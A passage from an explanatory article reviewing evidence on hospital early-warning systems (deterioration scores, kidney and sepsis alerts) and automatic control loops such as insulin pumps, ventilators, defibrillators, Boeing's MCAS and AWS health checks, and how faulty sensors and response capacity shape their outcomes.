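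The trial assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, to work with or without the score. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients in units using the score died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Hospital stays were also about 4% shorter, according to a corrected figure cited by Yin and colleagues. Because the trial randomised units rather than patients, a few units with healthier patients could explain part of the 0.4-percentage-point difference in deaths. The result needs repeating in other hospitals, but unlike the SCREEN result, it is visible in the raw death rates.

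Patients in the CONCERN group had more unplanned transfers to intensive care. Yin and colleagues point out that a transfer can mean either that a patient got worse or that staff recognised the problem and moved the patient in time. Transfers can therefore rise while deaths fall, and a hospital that judged its warning system by transfers alone might switch off an effective system.

Yin and colleagues also combined the smaller trials. In their main analyses, they left out CONCERN, which included intensive care units, and SCREEN, which followed patients for longer. An odds ratio below 1 in the table favours monitoring, and the ranges are 95% credible intervals.

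| Type of monitoring, compared with usual care | Odds ratio for death | Odds ratio for transfer to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules applied to the patient's record | 0.91 (0.35 to 2.30) | 1.20 (0.56 to 2.59) |
| Predictive models, including machine learning | 1.22 (0.61 to 2.31) | 0.95 (0.58 to 1.52) |
| Continuous sensors | 0.70 (0.36 to 1.29) | 0.70 (0.37 to 1.28) |

Every range includes both a large benefit and a serious harm, and Yin and colleagues have very low confidence in all the estimates. Continuous sensors look best, but no randomised trial has compared the three approaches directly. The unfavourable estimate for predictive models comes from only two trials. In one, CoMET, only some beds had a display of the patient's predicted risk. Clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker to those beds, which alone could make the display look dangerous.

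### An alert that may have done harm

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Software can detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and alert the patient's doctors. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a report on a randomised trial, lists ten earlier studies without randomisation, seven of which found better outcomes for patients. The three earlier randomised trials found less benefit and some signs of harm.

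The most worrying result came from a 2021 trial by Wilson and colleagues in six US hospitals. In the non-teaching hospitals, more patients died in the alert group than in the usual-care group. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* notes that the results differed widely between hospitals. Wilson's 2015 trial had found more dialysis among surgical patients whose doctors received alerts.

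The higher death rate applies to a subgroup of one trial, so it may be partly due to chance. If it was real, the reason is unclear. The alert flagged a problem but did not treat it. An alert of this kind raises the gain of the feedback loop, meaning it prompts a stronger response, without making that response more accurate. Doctors who feel they must respond may give fluids to a patient whose heart cannot cope with them, or stop a drug the patient needs. Smaller hospitals may also have fewer kidney specialists to ask.

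Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with fewer deaths, but the injury was less likely to progress. Alerts evidently changed what doctors did, and some of the changes look sensible. Doctors who received them consulted kidney specialists more often, prescribed fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers that can damage the kidneys, and used more dialysis.

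Some hospitals have combined the alert with a care bundle, a fixed set of treatment steps. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports that deaths fell at a South American teaching hospital after staff introduced both. However, more patients in the later group had an injury that stayed mild. This might be due to better care or a healthier mix of patients, and it is hard to tell which from a before-and-after comparison.

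### What studies without randomisation add

Most hospitals that install a warning system do not test it in a randomised trial, so most of the evidence comes from other comparisons, some much more reliable than others.

One of the better studies, by Gallo and colleagues, examined alerts from the Epic Deterioration Index at Stanford. It compared patients who scored just above the alert threshold of 65 with patients who scored just below it. Such patients are much alike except that only those above the threshold trigger an alert, so the comparison can substitute for randomisation, a method called regression discontinuity. Among 963 patients, the risk of an escalation (a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) was 10.4 percentage points lower at the threshold for those with an alert. The two groups did not differ measurably in other ways.

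The confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the benefit could be tiny or very large, and the estimate applies only to patients near the threshold. Fewer escalations are also weaker evidence of benefit than fewer deaths would be. If the alert has already brought a physician to the bedside, the patient may not need a rapid response call, even if the illness takes the same course.

An older study of 19 US hospitals, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020), did measure deaths. The hospitals started using their warning system at different times, so the study compared patients who reached the alert threshold in hospitals with the system to those who reached it in hospitals still waiting for it. A review by Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*,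 reports that across 43,949 hospital stays, the risk of death within 30 days of the alert was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Because some hospitals were always still waiting, a general improvement in care is less likely to explain the difference. But the hospitals did not adopt the system in random order, and those that were ready first may have differed from the rest.

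A plain before-and-after comparison has no such protection. Nahass and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2026) made one, covering 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals that had introduced the Epic Deterioration Index. According to *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, an announcement by Rutgers Health, one of the institutions involved, the share of these patients who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% after it. The share seen by rapid response teams rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

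These are large changes in patients who were very ill. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjusting for differences in the patients' risk, so part of the improvement came from a change in who the patients were. The adjusted figure corresponds to about three fewer deaths per 100 stays, while the teams saw about 12 more patients per 100 stays. If the extra visits produced the whole benefit, about one in four of them must have saved a life, which seems too many. Teams may also have arrived earlier for patients they would have seen anyway, and the hospitals trained their staff at the same time. Some of the fall might have happened without any of these changes.

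Death rates often fall for reasons other than monitoring. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined records of 718,000 patients in four groups of NHS hospitals between 2010 and 2020. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the hospitals introduced sepsis screening, but once the analysis adjusted for trends that had begun earlier, the reduction was significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced screening tools.

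Researchers can estimate a new system's effect by forecasting what would have happened without it, but the estimate then depends heavily on the forecast. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, did this for COMPOSER, a model that warned nurses of possible sepsis in two emergency departments in San Diego. Among patients with sepsis, 10.3% died before the launch and 9.5% died in the five months after it. The forecast for those five months without COMPOSER was 11.4%, so the study reported a benefit of 1.9 percentage points. More than half of that benefit comes from the forecast rise in the death rate, from 10.3% to 11.4%, rather than from the observed fall.

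The largest apparent benefit comes from *Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards* (Rowland, Saha and colleagues, 2025), which compared medical patients on different wards of the hospital where Khanna and colleagues ran their trial. Some wore the same type of wrist monitor as in that trial, and others received only routine checks. Among patients matched for age, other illnesses and several further characteristics, those who received only routine checks had 2.79 times the odds of death or intensive care.

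Such a large effect from a wrist monitor would be surprising. Rowland and colleagues could not match patients by the diagnosis that brought them to hospital, which they describe as their main limitation. Patients also had to wear the device for at least 12 hours to count as continuously monitored, so anyone who died or went to intensive care within 12 hours of arriving could only be in the other group. Rapid response calls were about equally common in both groups, which makes it harder to see what staff could have done differently. In the randomised trial, the reduction in transfers to intensive care was much smaller and could have been due to chance, although its patients had had surgery and those in Rowland's study had not.

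### Comparing prompt and slow responders

Studies can also compare patients whose clinicians responded promptly to an alert with patients whose clinicians did not. The best-known example is a 2022 study of TREWS, a machine-learning system that alerts clinicians to possible sepsis and asks them to confirm it. The system monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis. As Boussina and colleagues recount, patients had fewer deaths, less organ failure and shorter stays when a clinician had confirmed the alert.

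Every patient in this comparison triggered an alert, so it cannot show what would have happened without the system. It compares patients whose clinicians responded differently, and those responses depend partly on the patient. Sepsis is easy to confirm in a patient with a cough, a fever and an obvious finding on a chest X-ray, but takes longer to confirm in a patient with cancer, heart failure and a vague decline, who is also more likely to die however quickly a clinician clicks on the alert.

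A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 600 patients have straightforward sepsis and 10% of them die, while 400 have complicated illnesses and 20% of them die. Suppose also that a faster response wouldn't change any patient's outcome, and that clinicians respond promptly to 80% of the straightforward cases and 30% of the complicated ones.

| Response | Straightforward cases | Complicated cases | Deaths | Death rate |
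|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 480 | 120 | 48 + 24 = 72 of 600 | 12% |
| Slow | 120 | 280 | 12 + 56 = 68 of 400 | 17% |

A prompt response appears to prevent five deaths per 100 patients, although it prevents none. Researchers can adjust for how complicated each case was if the records describe it, but much of what makes a clinician hesitate is never recorded. Staffing adds to the problem because a ward with enough nurses answers alerts sooner and also does many other things better.

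The bias can also work in the other direction. If clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, faster responses will be associated with more deaths, which may hide a real benefit. Taj and colleagues chose not to combine the TREWS and COMPOSER estimates because TREWS compares how clinicians responded to an alert, while COMPOSER compares a hospital's results with a forecast for the same hospital.

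Similarly, in the COMPOSER study, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics for a typical 80-year-old man was 7.7 hours if the nurse answered the alert with "Will Notify MD Immediately" and 14.5 hours if the nurse chose "No Infection Suspected". Telling the physician probably speeds up treatment, but nurses who suspected no infection had presumably seen different kinds of patients, and for some of them, later antibiotics or none would have been the right decision.

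### The score, the routing or the staff

The systems in these studies differ in who receives the warning and what that person is supposed to do with it.

| System | Who received the warning | What they could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist monitor (Khanna and colleagues) | The patient's nurse, then other nurses, then the unit manager | Respond as they judged best | Less time with low oxygen, no clear change in deaths |
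| SCREEN | Bedside nurse, charge nurse and medical team | Acknowledge the alert, assess the patient, test and treat for sepsis | 15% lower adjusted risk of death, with some harms |
| CONCERN | The care team, through an hourly score | Respond as they judged best | Deaths 0.55% with the score, 0.95% without |
| Epic index at Stanford | Nurse and physician | Meet and work through a checklist | Fewer escalations near the threshold |
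| Epic index in 11 hospitals (Nahass and colleagues) | Rapid response team | Assess the patient | Deaths 23.1% before, 18.6% after |
| Remote monitoring (Escobar and colleagues) | Nurses outside the hospital | Review the record and contact the rapid response team | 16% lower adjusted risk of death |
| COMPOSER | Emergency department nurse | Decide whether to tell the physician | Deaths 9.5%, compared with a forecast of 11.4% |

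The quality of the score doesn't seem to be the main factor. SCREEN used a simple count of three warning signs, and its adjusted benefit was about as large as the one Escobar and colleagues found with a statistical model. In a 2013 trial described in *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, but they went to a nurse manager, and patients did no better than those whose alerts nobody received. One would expect this result if the person who gets the warning can't do much about it.

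Update frequency doesn't explain the results either. The wrist monitor recorded vital signs every 15 seconds, whereas CONCERN and the system that Escobar and colleagues studied updated their scores every hour. The two slower systems were associated with fewer deaths. The wrist-monitor trial was too small for a fair comparison, but hourly updates are evidently frequent enough to be useful. How quickly staff reached the bedside would be more informative, but studies seldom report it.

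Who receives the warnings affects what staff do. The Epic index led to fewer escalations (a measure that includes rapid response calls) when Stanford sent its warnings to the patient's own nurse and physician. In the 11 hospitals that sent them to the rapid response team, calls to that team rose by almost half. A manager who saw only the number of calls might conclude that the same score had worked in one place and failed in the other.

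It is less certain whether better routing saves lives. *Effects of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alert and Trigger Systems* (Chua, Azimirad and Chia, 2025) reviewed 18 studies of systems that warn somebody besides the bedside nurse. Among patients who met the alert threshold, cardiac arrests were 40% less common with such systems, but this figure comes from two before-and-after studies. Deaths were 20% less common, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 5% increase.

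Sending the warning directly to the specialists is not enough by itself. The 2014 trial *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* used this approach and is the other trial behind the unfavourable estimate for predictive models in the review by Yin and colleagues. The 11 hospitals in the study by Nahass and colleagues also sent warnings directly to the specialists, but they spent several years refining the alerts and training staff as well. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of that study and an executive of the hospital group, attributed the fall in deaths to "the partnership around the algorithm".

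The best clues about staffing come from places that used the same software and routing but got different results. COMPOSER was associated with a significant fall in deaths at one of its two hospitals, which mainly serves patients with few other options for care, but with no significant change at the other, a highly specialised centre. In a 2015 study that *Predicting Patient Deterioration* summarises, deaths fell on a ward with older and sicker patients but not on a second ward in the same hospital. Wilson and colleagues' kidney alert also had different effects in different hospitals. Since the score and routing were the same in each comparison, the different results could be due to differences in patients, staff or the quality of care beforehand.

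Escobar and colleagues' system included nurses outside the hospital, who read the record of each patient with a high score before contacting the rapid response team. This gave the ward an additional check on these patients and reduced unnecessary calls to the team. The hospitals without the system had neither the alerts nor the extra nurses, so it's unclear from the study how much of the benefit the nurses would have achieved alone. Risk scores can also change how existing staff are assigned. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a Canadian study of a warning system called CHARTwatch, in which nurses used the risk information when deciding who should look after which patient.

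On this evidence, most of the benefit probably comes from the response, and the score matters mainly because staff use it to decide where to go. A direct test would give the comparison wards the same additional nurses and training but no score. The trials now in preparation address somewhat different questions. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* describes a London trial in which all 200 patients will wear sensors but only half will have active alerts. This again separates the effect of the alerts from that of the sensors, but the trial is far too small to detect a difference in deaths. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, plan a larger trial across several South Korean hospitals. It has a stepped-wedge design, so, as in SCREEN, the analysis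 will have to separate the effect of the software from whatever else changes while the hospitals introduce it.

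## What happens when the loop acts without waiting for a person?

In the hospital trials, a warning could help a patient only if someone responded effectively. But insulin pumps, ventilators, implanted defibrillators, aircraft and data centres contain loops that measure, decide and act by themselves. The medical loops often hold a measured quantity closer to its target than people do, although two large recent trials found that this did not improve patients' outcomes. In the worst failures, the loop worked as designed but acted on a wrong measurement.

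The systems described here choose their actions using fixed rules or control formulas rather than machine learning, though some insulin systems adjust their settings to each user over time. The failures of these systems therefore have little to do with opaque AI models, and a learned controller that relied on the same sensors could fail in most of the same ways.

### Insulin pumps that set their own dose

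People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too much insulin makes glucose fall too low, which can cause seizures and coma. Too little for too long leads to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body burns fat because it can't use glucose.

An automated insulin system consists of a sensor under the skin, a control program and a pump. Every few minutes, the sensor measures glucose in the fluid between the cells, where changes lag several minutes behind those in the blood. After each reading, the program predicts how glucose will change, allows for insulin that has not yet taken effect, and raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin. Most systems are "hybrid", meaning that the user still tells the pump about meals, because insulin given only after glucose starts to rise works too late.

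Suppose a user's glucose is 180 mg/dL, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 40. Closing the gap takes 1.75 units. If one unit from an earlier dose has not yet acted, the program gives only 0.75. A program that ignored earlier doses and repeated the full correction every five minutes could give 21 units in an hour, before the first dose had taken full effect. Sterman's beer-game players made the same mistake when they reordered beer that was already on its way.

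*Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems* (Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 randomised trials of seven systems. Users spent 70.8% of the day in the usual target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL in trials of adults, and 64.1% in trials where the average age was under 18. These figures describe only people who used an automated system. For a comparison with other insulin treatment, the paper cites an earlier meta-analysis, which found that automated systems increased time in range by 10.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 13.4), or about 2.6 hours a day.

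The gain looks larger in type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026) put it at 22 points across ten trials with 786 adults in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 adults on dialysis spent 52.8% of the time in range with a fully automatic system, compared with 37.7% with conventional treatment. The one severe episode of low glucose during the automatic period happened while the control program was not running.

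Time in range is an imperfect measure of success because it comes from a glucose sensor, often the same one that guides the pump. If that sensor is wrong, the pump gives the wrong dose, but the recorded time in range can still look good. HbA1c, a laboratory test that reflects average glucose over two to three months, provides an independent check. In the earlier meta-analysis, HbA1c fell by 0.35 percentage points more with automated systems than with other treatment, so the improvement is real, though less striking than the hours in range suggest. Di Molfetta and colleagues also found statistical signs that small trials with weaker time-in-range results may be missing from the literature.

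### Sensors that read too low

In November 2025, Abbott Diabetes Care told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus sensors because they could show glucose as lower than it was. As of November 14, Abbott had counted 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. Fox Business' *7 deaths linked to faulty blood glucose monitors* reports that 57 of those injuries and none of the deaths occurred in the United States, where about 3 million sensors were affected, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries*. By January 7, 2026, the count of serious injuries had risen to 860, while the count of deaths remained at seven, according to the FDA notice *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*.

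The counts include people who choose their own doses, and they don't show how many of the injured used an automatic pump. But the fault affects both groups similarly. A person who sees a false low may eat sugar or skip an insulin dose, and both raise their true glucose. An automatic pump cuts the insulin without waiting for the person to decide. Pinnacle Health's *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue*, a notice to medical practices in New Zealand, warns that Ypso pumps running the CamAPS control program can deliver less insulin in response to the false readings. It also reports that patients with ketoacidosis went into intensive care, but doesn't specify how many used pumps.

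The harm an insulin pump does depends on the type of sensor error. Feedback cannot correct its own sensor, so a sensor that always reads 60 mg/dL too low would leave the user's true glucose near 170 while the screen showed the target of 110. That is unhealthy over the years but not an emergency. If the sensor is stuck at 60 mg/dL whatever the true level, the program stops the insulin and never restarts it, and glucose can rise without limit. *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems* points out that an error in the trend can be worse than an error in a single reading. A program that predicts future glucose depends heavily on the trend.

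Stopping the insulin is normally the cautious choice, because a pump can't take back insulin it has already given. But when the low glucose readings were false, stopping it was dangerous. A pump's own safety check can also stop insulin wrongly. In November 2026, Newsroom America summarised an FDA notice about certain Tandem Mobi pumps, in which false alarms about a blocked tube can suspend insulin delivery. The notice reported 1,248 serious injuries by October 28.

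Sensors can also read too high, which can lead to an overdose of insulin. epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled* (2024) describes an earlier recall of sensors that could have this fault, with two injuries and no deaths reported. The difference in reported harm between the two recalls doesn't show that false lows are more dangerous, since the number of faulty sensors may have been very different.

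The simplest protection is a finger-prick blood test, which doesn't rely on the sensor. *Contemporary Diabetes Technology and the Patient Experience* quotes a woman with about 20 years' experience of type 1 diabetes whose sensor gave "urgently low" alerts when she did not feel low. Her finger-prick test read 400. She was awake and knew what low glucose felt like, but a sleeping user or a small child is much less likely to notice the mismatch.

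Warning users was also difficult. A pump can cut insulin within minutes of a false reading, but the sensor correction took months to reach everyone. In November, Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines and devices regulator, told clinicians in *Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)* (2025) that they need not contact patients, because patients would have received a message in the sensor's app. After reports of severe harm, the country's health service later started a national response, and telephone health services began contacting about 1,800 users. Pinnacle Health notes that some users had apparently not received or understood the earlier warnings, and that suppliers had probably sent out some of the affected sensors after the recall.

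### Ventilators and oxygen control

A ventilator moves air in and out of the lungs of a patient who can't breathe well enough alone. Staff normally set its pressure, breathing rate and oxygen level, and adjust them as the patient's condition changes. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a commercial system, makes most of these adjustments itself. It measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath and oxygen saturation through the skin. According to *ACTiVE*, The Bottom Line's review of the main trial, the software uses established formulas to choose the size and rate of breaths that need the least work, and keeps changing the settings to stay within target ranges.

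Staff set the ranges by selecting a preset for the patient's condition, such as brain injury or chronic lung disease, and they can override it at any time. As the patient recovers, the ventilator gradually reduces its support, and it restores the previous level if breathing weakens or oxygen falls.

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the ACTiVE trial, which tested this system in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The analysis covered 1,201 adults. The main outcome was the number of days in the first 28 that a patient was alive and off the ventilator, counted as zero for anyone who died. The median was 16.7 days with automatic control and 16.3 days with conventional care, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

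| Outcome | Automatic control | Conventional care |
|---|---|---|
| Median days alive and off the ventilator | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Died within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Severe low oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Needed a rescue treatment, such as being turned face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

Only the last two rows clearly favour automation, and neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The comparison was demanding because conventional care followed a strict protocol in hospitals with a special interest in ventilation. The Bottom Line suggests that automation might do better where staff and expertise are scarcer, which is plausible, but ACTiVE did not test this. The result is still evidence that the machine can take over much of the adjusting without obvious harm.

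Automatic oxygen control in extremely premature infants has had similar results. These infants often have sudden falls in oxygen, but too much oxygen can damage their eyes and lungs. Franz, Maiwald and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes*, randomly assigned 1,082 infants in 32 intensive care units to routine manual control, either alone or with an automatic controller. Of the infants with the controller, 39% died or developed one of three serious complications, compared with 41% of the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.90 (97.5% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.24), so a worthwhile benefit and some harm both remain possible. The trial stopped early because it recruited too few infants.

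Earlier studies had shown that these controllers keep infants' oxygen in the target range for longer. *Closed–loop oxygen usage during invasive mechanical ventilation of pediatric patients (CLOUDIMPP)* found that 33 older children spent 95.7% of the time in the best range with automatic control, compared with 65.6% with manual control. Each period of control lasted only two hours, too short to affect recovery. A controller can evidently regulate a reading very well even when that reading is only loosely connected to what happens to the patient weeks later.

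Neither large trial provides much evidence about faulty sensors. ACTiVE excluded patients whose oxygen readings were likely to be unreliable, including those with carbon monoxide poisoning. Ordinary skin sensors read blood carrying carbon monoxide as blood carrying oxygen, so an automatic ventilator could reduce oxygen for a patient who badly needs it. Franz and colleagues recorded four serious incidents involving the controller's software. None caused apparent harm, but the researchers recommend testing such algorithms before routine use.

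### Defibrillators that wait before they shock

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart's electrical signals through a wire and treats dangerous fast rhythms with either rapid pacing pulses or a shock. The patient may lose consciousness within seconds, so the device cannot wait for a physician's approval. It follows preset rules, mainly about how fast the heart must beat, and for how long, before it intervenes.

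Trials have found that a device that treats arrhythmias can be safer when it is slower to act. *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* (AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues, 2026) describes MADIT-RIT, a trial with 1,500 patients that compared conventional settings with two more cautious ones. One cautious setting reserved treatment for higher heart rates, and the other made the device wait longer before treating. Under conventional settings, 20% of patients received treatment they did not need, compared with about 4% under the cautious settings. The risk of death was 55% lower with the higher rate limit than with conventional settings. The reason is less certain. An unnecessary shock or burst of pacing can itself disturb the heart, but a trial with few deaths can also exaggerate a benefit.

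A second trial, ADVANCE III, changed only how many short intervals between heartbeats the device had to detect before acting. The standard rule required 18 of the last 24 intervals to be short, while the cautious rule required 30 of 40. At 200 beats a minute, 18 intervals take 5.4 seconds and 30 take 9 seconds. The extra time let some harmless episodes end by themselves. Inappropriate shocks fell from 11.6 to 5.1 per 100 patient-years, without an increase in fainting or deaths.

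Waiting can help here, even though delay made the loop unstable in the earlier calculations, because a shock is a single large action rather than one of a series of corrections. The delay gives the device time to check whether any action is needed, as long as the patient can survive the wait.

The choice of treatment also limits the harm from a wrong reading. In PainFREE Rx II, a trial of 634 patients, rapid pacing ended about 70% of fast episodes without a shock. A device that tries pacing first spares many patients a painful shock, and a wrong reading is more likely to result in only a few unnecessary pulses.

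These rules don't fully protect a patient against a broken sensor. In 2007, Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis leads, the wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart, because some had fractured. A fractured lead can produce electrical noise that the device counts as heartbeats. If the noise lasts long enough to satisfy the waiting rule, the device may shock a patient who is awake and whose heart is beating normally, possibly several times. Devices limit the harm by capping the energy of a shock and the number they deliver in one episode, but the shocks are still frightening for the patient.

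### Two aircraft systems that push the controls

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are concentrating on something else or have passed out in a hard turn. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If only an immediate maneuver will prevent a crash, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots.

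Its engineers made "do no harm" their first requirement, staying out of the pilot's way their second, and preventing collisions their third. The system therefore acts so late that an alert pilot would already have pulled up. A pilot can override it, and a false activation usually causes a few seconds of unwanted climbing. It can't avoid obstacles that aren't on its map, such as other aircraft.

The Boeing 737 MAX also had a loop that moved the aircraft's controls without waiting for the pilots, but with a very different outcome. The MAX's larger engines tended to lift its nose in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS. It tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a small vane on the fuselage measured too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

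On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that vane read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain used the electric trim switches to raise it. MCAS could start again five seconds after each correction. The crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, another false vane reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which killed 157 people.

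Boeing had limited the size of each MCAS movement to 2.5 degrees of tail angle, but not the number of movements. If the pilots reversed only part of each movement, the rest accumulated. For example, if they reversed 2 degrees each time, after five movements the tail would be 2.5 degrees from where it started, the same as after one full movement that nobody reversed.

The pilots could have stopped MCAS with two switches that cut power to the tail motor. A crew flying the same Lion Air aircraft the day before used them and landed safely. But the airline's pilots did not know MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a crew would respond correctly within about four seconds. According to a 2020 US congressional investigation, Boeing had evidence that a response slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic.

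The faulty vane also made the problem harder to diagnose. It set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and it made the captain's and first officer's instruments show different speeds and altitudes. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to MCAS while these other warnings were going off. One broken sensor thus fed false data to the automatic loop and distracted the people who were supposed to catch its mistakes. The Ethiopian crew used the cut-off switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could hardly turn the wheel that adjusts the tail manually.

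Boeing's later version compares both vanes and does nothing if they disagree substantially. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and its input is always small enough for pilots to counter with the control column.

### Health checks that removed healthy servers

Large computing systems depend on automatic repair because no human team could replace every failed component in time. On October 19 and 20, 2025, several such repair loops at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing capacity to other companies, made an outage in northern Virginia worse. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the outage in detail.

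The trouble began in software that updates the internet addresses of a database service called DynamoDB. Three copies of a program could each apply new plans for these addresses, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. Before starting, each copy checked once that its plan was newer than the one in use. One copy then ran so slowly that its check was out of date by the time it applied its plan, and it overwrote a newer plan that another copy had already installed. The faster copy then deleted the older plan as outdated, which left the database's main address empty.

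Engineers took more than two and a half hours to restore the addresses. When the database returned, the system that manages AWS's physical servers tried to renew its connections to all of them. There were so many that renewals expired before they finished, then rejoined the queue and made it longer. This loop ended only after engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines.

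The next problem involved load balancers, which spread work across many servers. AWS regularly runs health checks on each part of this system and removes any part that fails. That morning, the health-check system brought new servers into service before their network settings had arrived. Healthy equipment therefore alternately failed and passed its checks, and the software kept removing it and putting it back. The constant switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered a stronger automatic response, which took much larger blocks of capacity out of service.

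AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am. Engineers knew something was wrong for nearly three hours before they switched off the automatic response that was removing capacity. When they did so at 9:36 am, the healthy equipment went back into service and the connection errors stopped.

Removing one server is safe, but removing many can overload the rest. If 100 servers share the work equally and one drops out, each of the others takes on about 1% more. If the checks wrongly remove 40, each of the remaining 60 has to do 67% more, and some may then actually fail. AWS promised to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove. With a limit of 10 servers in this example, the extra load would be at most 11%, however many false failures the checks reported.

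Putting a working server back on a list is easy, but some other automatic repairs were harder to undo. Redshift, a data-analysis service, automatically began replacing machines whose login credentials had expired. Because AWS could not launch new machines at the time, the replacements got stuck halfway and customers could not use the affected systems. Operators finished restoring those systems at 4:05 am on October 21, more than a day after the outage began.

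### Why some wrong readings did more harm

| System | Independent measurement | Limit on each action | Reversibility | Ease of override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | Finger-prick test, if the user does one | Limits on insulin given, but the pump can stop it entirely | Missing insulin is replaceable, excess insulin is not removable | Easy for an alert user who suspects a fault |
| INTELLiVENT-ASV ventilator | Blood tests and bedside staff | Preset target ranges | Mostly reversible within minutes | Easy, with staff nearby |
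| Implanted defibrillator | Little or none in many devices | Waiting rules, energy limits and a maximum number of shocks | A shock is irreversible | Hardly possible before the first shock |
| F-16 collision avoidance | Navigation data checked against a terrain map | One short recovery manoeuvre | Reversible if the aircraft has room | Possible, but within seconds |
| Original MCAS | A second vane, which the software ignored | 2.5 degrees each time, with no limit on repeats | Reversible at first, then increasingly difficult | Two switches, for a crew that recognised the fault |
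| AWS health checks | Many tests, but one cause affected them together | No effective limit on the total capacity removed | Easy for removed servers, slow for half-finished replacements | One setting, after hours of diagnosis |

Six cases are too few to rank these features, and the features interact. A defibrillator often depends on a single lead, as MCAS depended on a single vane, but its rules make it wait before shocking and stop after a certain number of shocks. Relying on one sensor seems tolerable when the total harm from a false reading is limited. Limiting each action is not enough if the loop can repeat it. For the insulin pump, even doing nothing becomes dangerous after several hours.

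The ability to override a system is also less useful than it first appears. MCAS was nominally under what Cobbaert's *Artificial Intelligence* calls supervisory control, but "no control" was probably the more accurate label for a crew that had never heard of it. The AWS engineers could switch off the faulty response at any time, but they first had to work out which part of a very large system was causing the trouble. A defibrillator's designers know nobody will intervene in time, so they have to set the limits in advance.

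Machine learning may soon choose some of these actions. AbuBaha and colleagues discuss controllers that learn from a patient's responses and have so far been tested mainly in computer simulations of the heart and circulation. They propose that a separate program with fixed limits should check each action and block unsafe ones. This program would block an extreme dose, but unless it had its own measurement of the patient's glucose, it would let a pump stop insulin because of a false low glucose reading, since stopping insulin is well within the permitted range.

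## How many alerts can people act on?

Unlike an insulin pump, which can respond to every reading it takes, a nurse with five patients can't answer every alert that software could send. In decision support, the number of alerts therefore matters as well as their accuracy. Frequent measurement finds some problems sooner but also produces more false alerts. These take up time and attention that staff need for the true ones, so past a certain point, extra monitoring can make patients less safe.

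### Why most alerts about rare events are false

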